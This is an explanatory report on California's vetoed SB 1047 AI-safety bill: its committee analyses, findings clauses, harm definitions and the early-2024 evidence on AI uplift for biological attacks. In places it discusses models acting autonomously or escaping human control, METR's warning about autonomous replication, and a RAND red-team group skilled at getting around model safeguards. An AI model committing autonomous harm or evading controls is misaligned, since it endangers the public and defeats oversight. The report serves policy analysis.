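# The legislative findings and committee analyses of California's SB 1047

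## What a California committee analysis is, and how SB 1047 moved through the Legislature

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 proposal to place safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in the last days of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never became law. Wiener was the bill's author, which in the California Legislature means the legislator who carries a bill, even if someone else drafted it. The bill's three sponsors, outside organisations that promote a bill and help to develop it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

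Two kinds of official justification for the bill survive. The findings section consists of four short clauses in the bill's text in which the Legislature declared why it was acting. Legislative staff also wrote twelve analyses as the bill went from committee to committee. Members of both houses voted on the findings as part of the bill, but nobody votes on an analysis. The analyses still contain most of the argument, because the findings are too short to include evidence and the floor sessions were brief. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in that news organisation's legislative database, lists recordings of four minutes for the Senate's first vote, fifteen for the Assembly's and two for the Senate's last.

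### The bill in its final form

The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to anyone who trained a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol with tests for "critical harm", the bill's term for mass-casualty weapons and for very costly or deadly cyberattacks or autonomous criminal conduct by a model. The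 developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The Attorney General was to enforce these rules through civil suits and receive statements of compliance and reports of safety incidents. Employees who disclosed violations were protected against retaliation. From 2027, a state agency was to reset the computing threshold with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, but it could not change the $100 million minimum. Other provisions required operators of large computing clusters to screen their customers and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

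### Who writes an analysis, and what goes into it

Consultants, who are committee staff, write the analyses and get little prominence in them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the first analysis of SB 1047, identifies its writer only by the initials "CK" in the heading. Assembly committees name the preparer. Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), on the bill that Wiener carried the year after the veto, lists Bennett as the preparer, with his committee and its telephone number. California Insider's *California bill to regulate artificial intelligence heats up AI debate* attributed the Assembly Judiciary Committee's July 2024 analysis to the committee's consultants, not its members.

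A committee analysis appears shortly before the bill's hearing in that committee. Going by the dates in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a record of the bill's versions, analyses and votes, members had four days to read the Senate Judiciary analysis and one day to read each of the two analyses from the Assembly's policy committees.

The Senate Judiciary analysis has the standard parts. Its heading gives the version of the bill under review and the hearing date, and marks the bill as "fiscal", which sends it to the appropriations committees as well. The heading is followed by a two-sentence digest, an executive summary, and a section on the existing law that the bill would change. That section is very short. It contains two entries on the powers of the state's Department of Technology and the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary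 care. The consultant found no California statute on the safety of AI models to list. The analysis then paraphrases the bill in nineteen numbered points.

The comments fill about 26 of the 38 pages. A consultant can argue in this part of an analysis, and this one did. The comments define artificial intelligence, review earlier statements of principle and warnings about AI, and go through the bill provision by provision, setting industry objections beside replies from the bill's author. The "stakeholder positions" section contains a statement from Wiener and long extracts from the letters of sponsors and opponents. The consultant reproduced these extracts, but they are advocacy and not statements by the committee. The registered positions follow as lists of names, with 41 organisations in support, including the three sponsors, and nine against. Related bills come last.

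Comments also record bargaining. A consultant who wants a change usually writes that "the author may wish to" make it, and if the author has already agreed to a change, the analysis notes the commitment. The Senate Judiciary analysis contains several examples of each. Its consultant worked with Wiener and others on a definition of artificial intelligence, both for this bill and as a start on harmonising the dozens of AI bills then pending. The final text kept that definition with slight rewording. The consultant also suggested audits by government or by accredited third parties. The June amendments required outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had also asked for stronger audits, so the consultant's suggestion may not have been what persuaded the author.

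### Policy, fiscal and floor analyses

Most of the case about AI risk appears in two policy analyses, which assess whether a bill is a good idea and whether its drafting works. These are the Senate Judiciary analysis and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June. Each committee has posted its full analysis on its website. Assembly analyses have a slightly different format, with a "synopsis" at the front, and the consultant used this one to take a side openly. It describes the bill's requirements as "not onerous" and its risk assessments as "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry. The Senate consultant had been more guarded, and found parts of the March text unclear or arguably too vague.

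Fiscal analyses come from the appropriations committees and concern cost to public bodies, so they are unlikely to contain much reasoning about catastrophic risk. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a later Senate Appropriations analysis, of the AI bill AB 1018, as an estimate of what state and local agencies would have to spend. The committees also work quickly. They set costly bills aside on a "suspense file" and decide on them together, and SB 1047 went onto that file in both houses. The Assembly committee had 315 bills on the file on 15 August, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the hearing.

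A floor analysis goes to every member of a house before the whole house votes on a bill. In the Senate, a separate office writes it. A packet from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2024) includes an example for an unrelated bill about mental health courts. It lists the bill's author, the amended version and the Assembly's vote, gives a one-sentence digest, and describes what the Assembly's amendments did to the bill. The description of the amendments matters when a bill returns to the house where it began. When SB 1047 returned to the Senate on 28 August, senators were voting only on whether to accept the Assembly's changes.

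### Twelve analyses and a moving text

The bill changed ten times between introduction and passage, sometimes substantially. Under the March text, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying a "positive safety determination", a conclusion that its model would have no "hazardous capability". This term meant the capacity to enable one of the listed large-scale harms. Drafters later renamed this route the limited duty exemption, and the June committee amendments deleted it. The March text covered any model above 10^26 operations or with similar performance, regardless of cost; by June the definition included the $100 million floor. The March text also placed a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. The June text moved it under a board in the Government Operations Agency, and the final text removed the division but kept the board and the agency.

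So a sentence from an analysis is evidence only about the version of the bill its writer was analyzing. The table matches each analysis to its version. The Senate Judiciary and Assembly Privacy analyses state which version they cover. For the others, the version follows from the order of dates in BillSponsor's record.

| Date of analysis (2024) | Analysis | Version of the bill | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
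| 29 March | Senate Judiciary | 20 March (stated) | Passed 9–0, 2 April |
| 19 April | Senate Governmental Organization | 16 April | Passed 11–0, 23 April |
| 3 May | Senate Appropriations | 30 April | Suspense file, 6 May |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations | 30 April, perhaps with that day's amendments | Passed 5–0, 16 May |
| 20 May | Senate Floor | 16 May | **Senate passed it 32–1, 21 May** |
| 17 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 5 June, as proposed to be amended (stated) | Passed 8–0, 18 June |
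| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary | 20 June | Passed 9–1, 2 July |
| 5 August | Assembly Appropriations | 3 July | Suspense file, 7 August; passed 11–3, 15 August |
| 21 August | Assembly Floor | 19 August | Further amendments, 22 August |
| 23 August | Assembly Floor | 22 August | **Assembly passed it 48–16, 28 August** |
| 28 August | Senate Floor | 22 August | **Senate accepted the changes 30–9, 29 August** |
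| 10 October | Senate Floor | Probably the final text | Posted after the veto of 29 September |

The June analysis describes provisions that are not in the 5 June version of the bill, because the consultant analysed the text as the committee was about to amend it and attached that text in full. The 5 June version still had the limited duty exemption, and the amended bill was not printed until 20 June.

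Opposition to the bill grew during the year. No senator voted against it in committee, and only one did on the floor in May. Three months later, nine senators voted against it, even though amendments had since removed several provisions that industry disliked. In the Assembly, 48 of the 80 members voted for the bill, a comfortable majority, and 16 were recorded on neither side.

The analysis dated 10 October, after the veto, was presumably written for a possible override vote. A vetoed bill returns to the house where it started, which may try to override the governor, and the last entry in the bill's history lists the veto as pending in the Senate. An override takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. In August, SB 1047 had received enough votes to meet that threshold in the Senate but had fallen six short in the Assembly.

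### What a court would make of them

California courts can consider committee analyses as evidence of what the Legislature meant. The usual guide is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Kaufman & Broad v. Performance Plastering* (2005). A plastering company in a dispute with a housebuilder had asked the court to take formal notice of several documents about a 1998 amendment to the tax code. The judges responded with general guidance and complained that many attorneys treated "every scrap of paper that is generated in the legislative process" as worth a court's attention.

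Under their guidance, a court turns to legislative history only when the words of a statute are open to more than one reasonable reading; if the words are plain, they govern. As a general rule, the document must also shed light on the view of the Legislature as a whole, not one member's private intent. Committee reports and analyses meet this requirement because they are routinely available to every member. Floor analyses, successive versions of a bill and hearing transcripts also meet it. An author's press releases and files do not, nor do letters to individual legislators or letters urging the governor to sign. Applying this distinction, the court accepted the reports of the two judiciary committees but refused a fact sheet by the bill's author, even though it had been found in a committee's file.

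Capitol Weekly's *Kaufman case and cognizable legislative history documents* reports that more than 80 later decisions cite the ruling with approval. The California Globe puts the number at more than 100 and adds that the state's Supreme Court has approved the ruling.

Under this test, a statement about SB 1047 that Wiener gave only to the press would not have counted. His statement in the Senate Judiciary analysis, which the consultant printed, would have had a better chance because it went to the whole Legislature. Still, courts are generally reluctant to assume that even a bill's author speaks for everyone who voted for it.

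Because SB 1047 was vetoed, no court will have to interpret its wording. The bill could still matter indirectly, because the California Court of Appeal also included "predecessor bills" in its list of usable materials, and SB 1047 has a plausible successor in SB 53, which became law in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, opens with SB 1047 and its veto. A judge interpreting unclear wording in SB 53 could therefore look back at the 2024 versions of SB 1047, perhaps to see what the Legislature had kept and dropped. It is less clear whether the judge could also use the analyses of SB 1047, because the court's entry mentions only the bills.

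## The findings section, clause by clause

A legislative finding is a statement in a bill that sets out a fact or belief on which the legislature bases the law. SB 1047's findings are in Section 2, which has fewer than 200 words. Clauses (a) to (d) cover California's lead in artificial intelligence, the benefits the Legislature expected, the threats it feared, and the state's role.

The bill's duties come later, in operative provisions that use the word "shall". A developer "shall" write a safety protocol, for example, and report a safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued a developer for ignoring these provisions. Capitol Weekly's *Is there a difference between intent and policy statements in statutes?* illustrates the distinction with video franchises. A law under which a franchise holder "shall provide equal access" creates an obligation, while a declaration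 that equal access is state policy only expresses the Legislature's opinion.

Unlike a finding, which declares a reason, a statement of intent declares a goal. Senator Wiener used such statements before and after SB 1047. In 2023 his office described his earlier proposal, SB 294, as an "intent bill", a type that lawmakers use to collect reactions before they write the full text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) likewise began with a sentence declaring an intent to enact safeguards for frontier models. A staff analysis, by contrast, is not part of the bill.

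### What findings do in court

Courts apply only rational-basis review to constitutional challenges against most economic regulation. The law survives if the legislature could reasonably have believed that it served a legitimate purpose. Judges applying this test do not require the legislature to prove its facts, but a finding gives them a stated reason for deferring to it. Micheli (2020), in *Are Legislative Findings and Declarations Necessary in Legislation?*, reports that bill drafters disagree about whether findings are worth including. He writes that even the sceptics accept that purpose language can help a law survive a constitutional challenge.

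Legislative findings do not prevent a law from being challenged in court. AB 290, a 2019 law on third-party payments for health insurance, had ten findings, and the California Globe reports that plaintiffs still challenged it in federal court for abridging the freedoms of speech, association and petition. Courts generally examine laws that burden speech more closely than ordinary regulation, so a developer who challenged SB 1047's publication requirements as compelled speech might have persuaded a judge to require more evidence than Section 2 contains.

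Courts also use findings to interpret unclear wording. In *Carter v. Dept. of Veterans Affairs* (2006), which the Supreme Court of California decided, a nurse at a state veterans' home had sued over sexual harassment by a resident. The operative text was ambiguous about whether employers were liable for harassment by people they did not employ. An introductory section of the 1984 act, which was never placed in the state's codes, mentioned harassment by "clientele", and the court took that word as evidence that the Legislature had meant to include such people. The court held that an uncodified section is still part of the law, but that statements of intent in it "do not confer power, determine rights, or enlarge the scope of a measure." SB 1047's Section 2 would also have been uncodified.

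A court applied that limit three years later in *Yeager v. Blue Cross of California*. Deborah Dunn Yeager's health insurer had offered her employer infertility coverage of up to $2,000 a year, and the employer had declined it. The statute required insurers only to offer coverage, on whatever terms the two sides agreed. Yeager cited a finding that infertility should be treated for insurance purposes like any other bodily dysfunction. Justice Rubin (2009) wrote that findings can clarify an ambiguous statute but cannot override its language. The Legislature had not specified an amount of coverage, and the court would not use the preamble to add one.

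If SB 1047 had become law, a startup that needed computing time could not have sued the state under clause (d). But a judge deciding what counted as an "unreasonable risk" could have consulted clause (c) and seen that the Legislature had weapons in mind. Section 7 would have encouraged that approach by telling courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". It is hard to predict how much weight a judge would have given the findings. Capitol Weekly's *Legislative findings and declarations versus intent statements in California Legislation* describes judicial reliance on them as inconsistent.

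### California's lead and the expected benefits

Clause (a) is mainly a factual claim that California is "leading the world" in AI innovation and research through its companies and "remarkable" universities. A ranking that put another place ahead would count against it. But the Legislature did not specify a measure, so a defender could cite a different ranking.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), which Governor Newsom signed five months before Wiener introduced the bill, makes almost the same claim about generative AI and adds that California is home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. It also credits San Francisco and San Jose with a quarter of all AI patents, conference papers and companies globally. The bill contains neither figure, though both were available to its drafters. By July 2025 the governor's count of leading companies had fallen to 32 of 50, according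 to the Office of the Governor of California's *Efficient and Effective Government* (2025). Neither order's recital identifies who compiled the ranking, but either count supports the claim in clause (a).

Clause (b) forecasts that AI "has the potential" to bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science, and to extend human creativity. Nearly all of this wording matches the executive order. The main change is that the bill's sentence covers artificial intelligence in general, while the order's covers only generative AI. Such a forecast is difficult to prove wrong, because a technology can disappoint for years and still have potential.

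Some evidence has appeared since. The Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) lists improved wildfire detection among the results of the state's generative AI projects. This is the state's account of its own programmes, and it covers detecting fires rather than forecasting or preventing them. The office's accompanying *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) still describes help with drug discovery and climate research as an opportunity.

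### The threat clause

Clause (c) is the only one that describes a danger. In it, the Legislature declared that people might be able to use future AI to create "novel threats" to the public if the technology was "not properly subject to human controls". The examples are the creation and spread of weapons of mass destruction, "such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities.

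This forecast has several qualifications. The danger depends on a failure of control, the Legislature declared only that AI "may" have a "potential", and someone would still have to use the AI to do harm. No number of uneventful years could refute this claim. A critic would have to show that even uncontrolled future systems could give a weapon maker nothing new. Confirming the claim would be much easier, since one sound test in which a model gave a would-be weapon maker substantial new help would probably be enough.

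The condition at the start also limits what the clause can justify, because the Legislature did not declare that proper controls were missing in 2024, that companies would fail to adopt them, or that a statute would supply them. A developer who believed voluntary safeguards were adequate could have agreed with all of clause (c) and still opposed the bill. In his 2026 order, Newsom similarly warned of new risks from generative AI "if developed or deployed without appropriate safeguards".

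The word "novel" could have done the most to make the claim testable, since a threat is arguably not new if a model only repeats what a library already holds. The findings don't define the word, but the operative text addresses the same problem. The bill as introduced counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and the final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain elsewhere.

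Clause (c) gives no source, probability, date or number, though some California findings include such details. Capitol Weekly's article reproduces a 2023 animal shelter bill whose findings state that shelters took in 472,840 homeless cats and dogs in 2021 and euthanized 37,021 of them. One of Micheli's examples, on prison rehabilitation, cites a dated report by the Legislative Analyst's Office. In *Certain Bill Statements Are Not Opinions*, Micheli (2026) argues that findings should be "factual, objective, and verifiable" and advises drafters to include a citation for each. Clause (c) does not meet that standard, but the standard is one commentator's advice, not a legal requirement.

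SB 1047 was meant to prevent a harm that had not happened, so its findings could not include a count of victims, as the shelter bill's did. Wiener told POLITICO in February 2024 that he wanted to act before it was too late, which he thought lawmakers had failed to do with social media. That aim explains the conditional wording better than it explains the missing citations, because the drafters could have cited a laboratory test, an expert survey or a government assessment. Newsom's 2023 order required state agencies to analyse, by March 2024, how generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. Section 2 does not mention that work, even in the final August text.

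The findings also contain no claim about how quickly AI was improving. The 2023 order described generative AI as "accelerating at an exponential pace", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis opened its summary with recent advances in processing power. The order also listed disinformation, deception and discrimination as risks alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks, while the Legislature listed only weapons.

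### The state's role and access to computing

Clause (d) combines a value judgement with a policy goal. It gives the state government an "essential role" in securing the benefits of AI while avoiding "the most severe risks". No experiment could disprove this, but someone could argue that the job belongs to the federal government. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, did so within two weeks of the bill's introduction. Its *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that the bill would undermine better federal work and hamper American innovation.

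The policy goal is that academic researchers and startups, as well as large companies, should have access to computing power. It assumes that researchers and startups lack this access, which the findings don't state. The 2023 order states part of this premise, that research institutions face "significant barriers" in obtaining enough computing power. Evidence that universities could already buy what they needed would weaken the case for the goal. The goal corresponds to the bill's proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, but even planning for it would have started only after the Legislature appropriated money.

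### What the findings leave out

The findings in Section 2 omit several things the bill relied on. They do not mention a model committing crimes with little human oversight, which was one of the bill's listed harms. They also leave out the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million damage figure that the bill used for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct. A smaller mismatch is that the operative text covers radiological weapons, which are not among the examples in clause (c).

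The most important omission from the findings is autonomous conduct by AI systems. Under clause (c), AI might "be used" to create threats, which describes misuse by people. The phrase "human controls" may allude to a model escaping control, but every example that follows is a weapon, so someone who read only the findings would think SB 1047 was about weapons. ITIF read the bill as aimed at systems "going rogue" as well as at misuse, and the operative text supports that reading.

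The gap does not make the bill defective. A legislature does not have to justify each provision in its findings, and the word "including" in clause (c) leaves room for threats that it does not list. Micheli (2020), in *Does Legislative Intent Language Trump Statutory Language?*, notes that the Legislature has sometimes enacted findings that were inconsistent with what the bill changed. SB 1047's findings are incomplete, which is a milder fault. Legislators may have had reasons for choosing 10^26 operations and $500 million, and for fearing autonomous crime, but the Legislature never declared them, so anyone looking for those reasons has to turn to the staff analyses.

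### Three versions compared

The findings in Section 2 have the same wording in the bill as introduced on 7 February, the version of 16 April and the enrolled text that went to the governor. The April version marks its changes inline and shows none in the findings. Even a clumsy phrase in clause (d), "access to compute is accessible", remained in the enrolled text. The provisions around the findings changed a good deal.

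| Part of the bill | Introduced, 7 February | Amended, 16 April | Enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Findings (a) to (d)** | Original wording | No change | No change |
| Title | Frontier Artificial Intelligence *Systems* Act | *Models* Act | *Models* Act |
| Self-certified route out of most duties | Positive safety determination; developers must assess whether they can make one | Limited duty exemption; developers may assess whether they qualify | None |
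| Unprompted behaviour that counts as a safety incident | A sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour | The same, if it materially raises the risk that someone uses a hazardous capability | Any such behaviour, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm |
| Separate finding on secrecy | None | None mentioned in the digest | Section 8 |

Because the wording of Section 2 did not change, readers cannot use it to trace how legislators' views of the risk developed during 2024. The reason it stayed the same is uncertain. Most likely, the negotiations were about duties and penalties, and opponents found little to dispute in such cautious clauses.

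The Legislature added only one finding, in Section 8. It did so because the final bill exempted unredacted safety protocols and auditors' reports from disclosure, and California's constitution requires a finding whenever a law limits public access to official records. The Legislature declared that these documents may contain proprietary information, or details about models that could threaten public safety if released. Unlike anything in Section 2, this finding identifies the provision it supports and gives a reason for it.

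## The harms the bill was meant to prevent

The findings mention only weapons, but the bill's definitions include other harms the Legislature feared. The Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant listed four kinds of harm based on the March text. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that caused mass casualties. The second was at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was at least $500 million in damage by a model that autonomously did something that would be criminal if a human did it. The fourth covered other threats of comparable severity.

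The bill used these harms to define a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to enable any of the harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model, even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. The Senate consultant saw the size of the harms as a limit on the bill's reach and described the "level of potential carnage" required as substantial.

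### From hazardous capability to critical harm

In June, amendments by Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, the consultants who prepared the analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dropped the term "hazardous capability" and kept only "critical harm". They explained that the bill alternated between the two terms and defined "critical harm" by reference to "hazardous capability". Their amendments also changed what the bill covered, and the enrolled bill changed it again.

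| | March text | June committee text | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Model's part in the harm** | Someone can use it to enable the harm | Causes or enables the harm | Causes or materially enables the harm |
| **Weapons** | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| **Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure** | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | Same amounts; the model must conduct the attack or give precise instructions |
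| **Autonomous conduct** | $500 million of damage from conduct that would be criminal in a human | Mass casualties or $500 million; serious or violent felonies only | Same amounts; limited human oversight; any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| **Other harms** | Comparable severity | Comparable severity | Comparable severity |
| **Main exclusion** | Harms not significantly harder to cause without a covered model | Harms from publicly accessible information | Harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |

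Under the bill's March text, a developer could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's hazardous capabilities to do critical harm. The rule for releasing a finished model mentioned only an individual. Read literally, it did not stop a company from releasing a model that was likely to do damage without anyone directing it. The word "cause" filled this gap in the June text, which prohibited release if the model could "cause or enable" a critical harm. That wording covers harm with or without a person directing the model.

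Adding "mass casualties" mattered for cyberattacks because an attack that shut down hospitals could kill many people and still cost less than $500 million. Under the March wording, a prosecutor would have had to count the deaths as "damage" or rely on the catch-all. The enrolled definitions still don't say how many casualties count as "mass casualties", although they set a dollar threshold for damage.

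The category of autonomous conduct was narrowed in June to serious and violent felonies, then widened again by August. California's lists of those felonies consist mostly of offences such as murder, robbery and arson, and generally leave out hacking and fraud. The June text might therefore not have covered a model that stole $600 million through online fraud, but the final wording would have.

### Misuse, autonomy and extinction

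The documents mix three different claims about risk. One is that people will use AI models to do harm. This is the claim in the findings, and the Senate consultant likewise described the bill's central concern as the potential for harm from powerful models "in the hands of malicious actors". It is the basis for the weapons category, most of the cyber provisions, and the requirement that operators of computing clusters identify their customers.

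A separate concern was that a model might do serious damage on its own. The bill covers this in its category of autonomous conduct and in its definition of a reportable safety incident, which includes a model doing something no user requested. The Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund sponsored the bill, also raised the concern in a letter that the Senate consultant reproduced.

The largest claim, that humans could lose control of AI systems and die out, is prominent in both analyses but appears in neither the findings nor the definitions of harm. The Senate consultant wrote of "existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses" and cited well-known researchers' warnings about extinction. Sharp and Tosney went further, opening their synopsis with an open letter from AI company employees that listed dangers from inequality and misinformation to human extinction.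 They then singled out extinction and called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that risk.

That description does not fit the bill. A cyberattack that costs $500 million is a serious crime, but it is far less severe than human extinction, and evidence that a model could help with the attack is weak evidence that it could cause extinction. A supporter could argue that a model able to escape human control would probably commit smaller crimes first, so rules against those crimes would also guard against extinction, but neither analysis contains that argument.

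A legislator who thought extinction was science fiction could still have supported the bill because of cyberattacks, while one who took extinction seriously had reason to ask whether a written protocol and an annual audit were enough. Staff were still pairing misuse with autonomy a year later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the successor bill, warned that a frontier model could design the next pandemic and, in the next sentence, that one could become autonomous.

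### Would the harm have been as easy without the model?

The phrase "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" is a counterfactual test. It counts only the danger a model adds beyond what would exist without it. For example, a chatbot that repeats a library book adds little danger by this measure, even if the book's contents are alarming.

Sharp and Tosney objected that the test excluded too much. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The example is weak, since a few stabbings would not amount to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, but the underlying point is sound. The test depends on how much the model helps a person who wants to do harm. When a model acts on its own, there may be no such person, and it makes little sense to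 ask how else the harm could have happened.

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The June amendments therefore dropped the comparison and excluded harms resulting from information in a model's output if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible".

The consultants acknowledged that this replacement would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. They also acknowledged that it didn't address information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording. In the enrolled bill, the exemption applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from sources other than a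 covered model or its derivatives. Two other exclusions covered harms to which the model or its developer had not materially contributed.

Suppose a chatbot coaches a biology student through growing a dangerous virus, using only facts from dozens of published specialist papers. Under the March test, the bill covers this if the coaching makes the task significantly easier. Under the June exemption, the developer could argue that all the information was public. The final wording weakens that defence, because an ordinary person could not reasonably find and assemble those facts. A court would still have to decide whether coaching counts as "information".

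The March text did not clearly cover a model that breaks into water utilities by itself, using software flaws that anyone can look up. A government hacking unit could do this without the model but an amateur could not, and the text did not specify for whom the attack had to be harder without the model. The later versions handle this case better because their exemption covers information a model provides, and here the harm comes from the model's own actions.

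A case with two companies tests the second flaw the consultants identified. One company's model produces a weapon recipe, someone posts it on a website, and a second company's model repeats it. The second company could have escaped under the March test, because by then the harm was no harder to cause without a covered model. It could also have escaped under the June exemption. The final text was evidently written to prevent this, but the company could still argue that its source was the website and not the first model.

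The final wording was better than the June exemption, but it lost a useful feature of the March test. That test was based on how much a model adds to what people can already do, which researchers can measure in an experiment. Whether information is "reasonably publicly accessible" depends more on what is on the internet than on the model.

### The $500 million floor

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but objected to this figure in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee's consultant quoted at length. The institute called the threshold "remarkably high" and said developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. A developer can test whether a model finds flaws in a power grid's software, but it has no comparable way to test whether the resulting attack would cause $400 million or $600 million in damage. The institute wanted developers to assess and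 reduce that risk regardless of how much damage was likely.

The institute also pointed out that the bill was inconsistent, because property damage counted for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but a weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties. A radiological device that made a city centre unusable without killing many people would have qualified only under the catch-all. The institute asked Wiener to remove the $500 million threshold and count property damage from weapons.

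The enrolled bill kept the $500 million figure, with annual adjustments for inflation from 2026, and its weapons category still required mass casualties. The June amendments partly met the objection by adding mass casualties as an alternative to the damage figure. The Senate consultant did not answer the institute's point, and neither analysis explained why the figure was $500 million. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, raised the property threshold to more than $1 billion, with death or serious injury to more than 50 people as an alternative.

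The institute had the stronger case on which models developers should test. The best argument for a high damage threshold is that it limited the bill to disasters and left ordinary cybercrime to existing law, but that argument is about which harms should create liability.

### The evidence in the analyses

The analyses contain very little evidence about any of the four categories. On weapons, the closest thing to evidence in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis is congressional testimony by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said outside experts had helped identify potential concerns with GPT-4, including information about the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons, but he did not say how useful that information would have been to an attacker. The consultant cited no experiment on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

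There was no study of AI-assisted hacking either. The Center for AI Safety's letter mentioned new demonstrations of AI agents that could write code and take hundreds of actions without human oversight. These demonstrations are relevant to cyberattacks but do not show that a model could damage critical infrastructure.

On autonomous conduct, the same letter quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR said that developers now needed to check whether systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to." This statement was the most specific evidence in either document, though it included no claim that existing models were dangerous.

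The consultant cited no evidence specifically for the catch-all category. The letter mentioned a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that unchecked AI could lead to a financial meltdown. That might have qualified as a comparable harm, but the consultant did not connect the warning to the catch-all.

Wiener made the broadest claim, telling the Senate committee that safety tests by developers and independent auditors had found no hazardous capabilities in current models, only "warning signs" that substantially larger ones might have them. He did not identify the tests or describe the signs. Sharp and Tosney asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely", also without citing a source.

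### What experiments had shown by spring 2024

Both analyses could have cited two experiments on biological weapons from January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the first, a study for the research institute RAND in which teams of three played malicious actors planning a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams and four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

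Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers calculated each plan's viability as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so excellent logistics could not make up for impossible biology.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64). No plan in the study reached the "satisfactory" range. One of the models refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet.

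Three additional teams had different backgrounds. Two knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last even though they had a model. The third, which was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. However, fewer experts assessed its plan, and those experts skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature.

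The RAND study provided useful evidence about the models of summer 2023, but it was small. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so the study could have missed a real benefit of up to about 0.8 points. The researchers judged that differences between teams mattered much more than access to a model. Because the exercise ended with a written plan, before any laboratory work, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its results when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack.

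OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

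These results fit Wiener's statement that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities. They offer little support for his "warning signs", unless one counts the small, uncertain gain among OpenAI's biologists. In the two policy analyses, the consultants quoted several warnings about catastrophe but left out both studies, which were the best available experiments and had found no clear effect. The omission did not make the bill unreasonable, because its duties applied to future models.

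### The evidence by October 2026

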